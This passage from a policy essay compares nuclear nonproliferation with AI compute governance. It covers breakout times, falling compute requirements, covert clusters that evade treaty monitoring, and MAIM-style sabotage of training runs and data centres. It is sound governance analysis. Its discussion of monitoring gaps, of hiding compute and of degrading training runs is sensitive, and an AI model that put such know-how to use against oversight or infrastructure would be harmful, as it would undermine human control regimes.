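To measure delay, a historian has to guess when a state would have succeeded without the controls. Iran looks like the best case for a long delay, but controls explain only part of it. Iran needed some twenty years to get about 2,000 centrifuges running, while the programmes in Kemp's study took 25 months on average to develop one. Some of that difference arises because building and running centrifuges in quantity takes longer than designing one. Other governments interfered with Iran's purchases, and Khan had sold it a troublesome design. But Iran also suspended much of its enrichment work between late 2003 and early 2006, while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany.

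In other cases, most of the gap was a choice. Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972. By 1990, President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, yet Pakistan did not test one until India did in 1998. India had been able to test since 1974 and came close several times.

| State and period | Length | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from first centrifuge work to about 2,000 machines | about 20 years | Supply problems and a poor design, plus a pause during talks |
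| Pakistan, 1972–1990 | at most 18 years | Building a device under supply controls |
| Pakistan, 1990–1998 | 8 years | Choice |
| India, 1974–1998 | 24 years | Mostly choice |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1994–2002 | 8 years | A negotiated freeze |

The threat of sanctions probably made Rao wait longer to test, but a delay that depends on a government's choice can end quickly. Vajpayee needed less than five weeks to go from a decision to a test, whereas a state without centrifuges would still have to obtain them after changing its mind. Anyone who credits export controls with the 24 years between India's tests will therefore overestimate how much delay the controls cause. Similarly, an AI developer that agrees to pause but keeps its chips can resume the same day.

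### A fixed amount of uranium and a falling amount of compute

Physics roughly fixes how much fissile material a bomb needs. Better designs use less, but a state in 2026 still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as the United States did in 1945. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, because researchers find better algorithms and better training data. If it falls at a steady rate, then

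**C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)**

where C₀ is the training compute needed today, t is the time that has passed and h is the halving time, the time in which the requirement falls by half. With an h of one year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ × 2⁻³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in order to prevent that capability would by then allow runs eight times larger than necessary.

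Nuclear history has a rough equivalent in the falling effort needed to make fissile material. A single wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people, while Kemp's small centrifuge plant would need only a few dozen. But that fall took decades and depended mostly on one invention, so governments had time to adapt their controls.

### How fast is the requirement falling?

Measured values of h differ widely. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so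 they multiply to about 44 over six years, which gives an h of 13 months.

Estimates based on larger models and more recent data show much faster progress. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of a given amount of compute by about 4.5 a year. That figure is partly a judgement, and it includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of a benchmark index with the least training compute. By that measure, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

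| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9× | 13 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Redwood Research | 4.5× | 5.5 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 3 months | 2.4 × 10²² |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 2 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in about 19 minutes. One likely reason for such high rates is distillation from a stronger model, whose compute isn't counted in the later model's total. Developers also optimise for the benchmarks. Still, a secret project could use distillation too, so it might benefit from much of the fall in compute even if that fall isn't really progress in algorithms.

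Small clusters probably benefit less from new methods than large ones do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain comes from a handful of innovations that help more in bigger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 times in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips that relies on published methods, it seems safer to assume that h is closer to a year than to two months. For a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, h could be much shorter.

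### The break in 2026

All of these measurements may be out of date. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on how well the company's models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analysed thirteen of these models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

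The analysis plots loss against the date of each model, and loss can fall because a company used more compute, used it better, or both. Only better use of compute lowers C(t), so the break does not mean that h is now a seventh of what it was. If better methods account for the whole break, h is now shorter than most of the older estimates, but if bigger runs account for it, h may not have changed.

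gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to draw on. On this account the break is a backlog clearing, and the rate should drop again. Other measures also leave room for doubt. METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain why two broader indexes of capability do not show the same break, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Somebody setting a compute threshold now has to allow for a halving time anywhere from a few months to a little over a year, and to revise the threshold as evidence comes in.

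### The frontier also moves

A falling compute requirement doesn't by itself let a hidden project catch up, because legal developers use the better methods too, and on far more chips. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress at the frontier had sped up on three of four measures. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies heavily on the gap in computing power between legal and covert projects. It assumes a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The covert project would have about 0.5% of the computing power used for legal research.

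Suppose such a project gets every new method but no more chips. To match what legal developers could do when it started, it needs the compute requirement to fall by a factor of 200, which takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 halvings. That is about three and a half years if h is 5.5 months, or a little over eight years if h is 13 months. Redwood Research estimates that training compute grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If legal developers kept that up for three and a half years, they would be using about 80 times as much compute as before, and the hidden project would be much further behind than when it started.

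This reassures only people who worry about a rival pulling ahead. If the concern is that anyone might train a model above some dangerous level, the hidden project still gets there in three and a half years, regardless of what others have. The reassurance also depends on legal developers being free to continue. Under a treaty that froze the frontier, the hidden project would catch up with the frozen models and then pass them. Such a freeze would probably also slow algorithmic research, which would lengthen h, but nobody has measured by how much. To deal with this, Plan A would let legal developers advance mostly by adding chips, since new algorithms, unlike data centres, can leak to a covert project.

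### What developers could do with the delay

Delay is valuable only if somebody makes use of the time. Some governments abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes before they had a weapon. Libya gave up its centrifuges before it had learned to run them, and Taiwan closed its programme in 1988 after a senior scientist defected and the United States insisted on closure. Longer delays gave governments more time to make such decisions.

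Pachocki proposes a different use of time for AI. Leading developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. A clear advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that better algorithms do not erode it, because a model that predicts text too well is over the limit however little compute was used to train it.

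Kaplan points out, however, that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay under the limit and still make its model much more capable. Only the developer can measure loss, unless it lets others test the model, whereas outsiders can estimate a site's computing power from its cooling equipment. A limit on loss could slow the pace of companies that want to cooperate, but it would not restrain a hidden project.

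### When is a warning useful?

A government that learns of a violation has to decide what to do and then do it. The warning is useful only if

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time**

where the breakout time is the time the violator needs to go from its present position to the prohibited capability. The IAEA plans its inspections around estimates of this kind. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium ready for use, within three months if the plutonium is still inside used fuel, and within a year if the material is natural or low-enriched uranium.

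Before the nuclear deal of 2015, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at two to three months. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium to raise this to at least a year. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. These estimates cover only the material, and building a weapon from it would take longer.

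A cluster's breakout time shrinks even if its owner never adds a chip. The compute needed for a capability falls as 2^(−t/h), so the time a fixed cluster needs to reach that capability falls at the same rate. A centrifuge hall, by contrast, takes the same time to enrich uranium for each bomb unless someone installs more or better machines.

| Position | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Iran before the 2015 deal | 2–3 months |
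| Iran under the deal | at least a year |
| Iran in July 2024 | 1–2 weeks |
| 10,000 H100s, capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days |
| The same cluster three years later, h of one year | 36 days |
| The same cluster three years later, h of 5.5 months | 3 days |

The AI figures leave out the months a developer might spend on reinforcement learning and testing after the main run. Even so, the outside estimates that gw cites put the largest commercial runs at only three to four months. Redwood Research expects faster algorithmic progress to shorten runs further, since a company cannot apply the latest methods to a long run already under way.

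Governments have been much slower than that. The IAEA had evidence by July 1992 that North Korea's declaration was false, and the Agreed Framework followed 27 months later. The response to Syria was quicker. In April 2007 Israel showed the United States evidence of a nearly finished reactor in the Syrian desert, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September. Five months was fast enough because a reactor has to run for many months before its fuel contains much plutonium. A five-month response would also be fast enough at first for the cluster in the table, which needs 290 days, but with an h of one year it would be too slow after about a year.

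Governments spent most of the time in these cases deciding what to do, and they can shorten that step by agreeing on a procedure in advance. The 2015 deal with Iran let any of its remaining members restore United Nations sanctions within about thirty days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but by then Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years. A fast procedure helps little if governments keep putting off using it.

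Earlier warning would give monitors a better chance to respond. A large data centre takes many months to build, as a reactor or an enrichment plant does, and monitors who find it during construction have the rest of that time to act. Once the cluster is running, its owner may be able to switch from permitted work to a forbidden run within a day, so monitors would have to watch it almost continuously.

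### Sanctions

Sanctions have worked best on governments that wanted something other countries could give them. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. Libya had spent years under sanctions and wanted to sell oil freely again, although the seizure of its centrifuge parts and the American invasion of Iraq, both in 2003, may have mattered as much. Restrictions on its oil exports helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. North Korea's government, which can let its people bear the hardship, has withstood the sanctions so far.

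Sanctions are less effective against a state that has already built nuclear weapons. The United States lifted most of its 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although neither country had given up any weapons. India's leaders had correctly judged that American anger would pass.

Sanctions also take months or years to hurt, so they cannot interrupt a training run that ends in a few weeks. They can punish the violator afterwards and perhaps deter the next one. Cutting off a cluster's rented chips or imported spare parts would work faster, but only against a state that depends on foreign suppliers for them.

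### The strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. The attack closed Iraq's most visible route to plutonium, and Iraq then pursued uranium enrichment in secret. Iraqi officials later called this a response to the bombing, which is plausible, though they also had a reason to blame Israel.

Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the strike, but the strike may not be the reason. Inspectors had been visiting the reactor, and it is unclear how much plutonium Iraq could have made there without their noticing. The attack led Iraq to replace a programme that outsiders could see with a larger, secret one, which ended only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed.

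The attack on Syria had a better result for Israel. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Syria cleared the site and put up another building, and nobody has found evidence that it tried again. It had relied on North Korean help and had few specialists of its own, and a civil war began in 2011. A programme that depends on one building and foreign expertise is much easier to end by force than one that employs thousands of trained people.

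### Iran since June 2025

Iran has the trained people. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Estimates of the delay varied from the start. A preliminary assessment by American military intelligence, leaked within days, put it at a few months. In July the Pentagon said it was one to two years.

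The IAEA also lost most of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear program because of the strikes. Before the war, it estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That amount contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Iran has not said what happened to this uranium. Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside.

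The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and fighting resumed on 8 July. In November Murphy reported that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Talks with the United States had stalled over the enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild the damaged sites, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). PressTV is a state broadcaster, and Iran has reason to sound confident, but Kemp's history of home-built centrifuges suggests that the claim about expertise is true.

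As far as outsiders know, Iran had not built a bomb by December 2026, so the strikes may have gained the time their supporters wanted. But they also left outsiders with much worse warning of any future attempt. Iran has enough material for ten bombs in an unknown place and may have a plant in another, so no outsider can now calculate its breakout time. A strike on a declared AI cluster would probably have a similar effect, since the owner would move any surviving chips and stop letting inspectors count them.

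### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want the threat of such attacks to replace a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power will let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. A rival that kept control of such an AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger, so other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

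Hendrycks and colleagues list forms of sabotage in order of escalation and expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases. A state would begin by spying on a developer's communications. It could then steal model weights or covertly degrade a training run, for instance by making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

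They doubt that a developer could protect itself. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the threat stable, they recommend that states:

- make the ladder and their willingness to use it known to each other
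- build data centres far from cities
- agree not to fortify them, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences
- accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services
- keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments

One attraction is that none of this needs a long negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it, but sabotage needs verification too. A state has to know that a project exists and roughly how far it has got before it can decide to attack. Intelligence agencies have often misjudged this, as with the Soviet bomb in 1949 and Iraq in 2002. The inspections on the list would help, but a government willing to admit inspectors might also be willing to sign a treaty.

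The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also looser than the name suggests. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage would punish research on suspicion, before any harm had happened. It is unclear what research would cross the line, because AI improves by degrees and already does a growing share of the work in leading companies. A rival could reasonably place the line at many points, including some that the United States and China have passed.

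Secrecy causes a further difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But an attack that the victim never notices delays one project and deters nothing. A state that knows its rivals can sabotage training may also blame them for its own bugs. States could publicise the capability while hiding each use of it, but that increases the risk of misreading, which the published ladder is supposed to prevent.

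Experience suggests that sabotage delays determined states but doesn't stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their idea to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It seems to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding its enrichment program. An AI developer could recover faster in one respect, because it can keep backup copies of its model's weights and resume an interrupted training run from the last good copy.

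Past strikes were also on countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with (Iraq, Syria and Iran), whereas a strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, and nobody has bombed North Korea's. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that this danger restrains both sides, and that a cyberattack on a cooling system is far less provocative than a missile. That is reasonable for the lower steps of the ladder, but those steps also delay a project the least.

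Finally, the proposal works only while a dangerous project needs a data centre too big to hide, as the leading projects do now. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, a state can get the same result from smaller sites, and the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to do so, much as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after losing the Osirak reactor.
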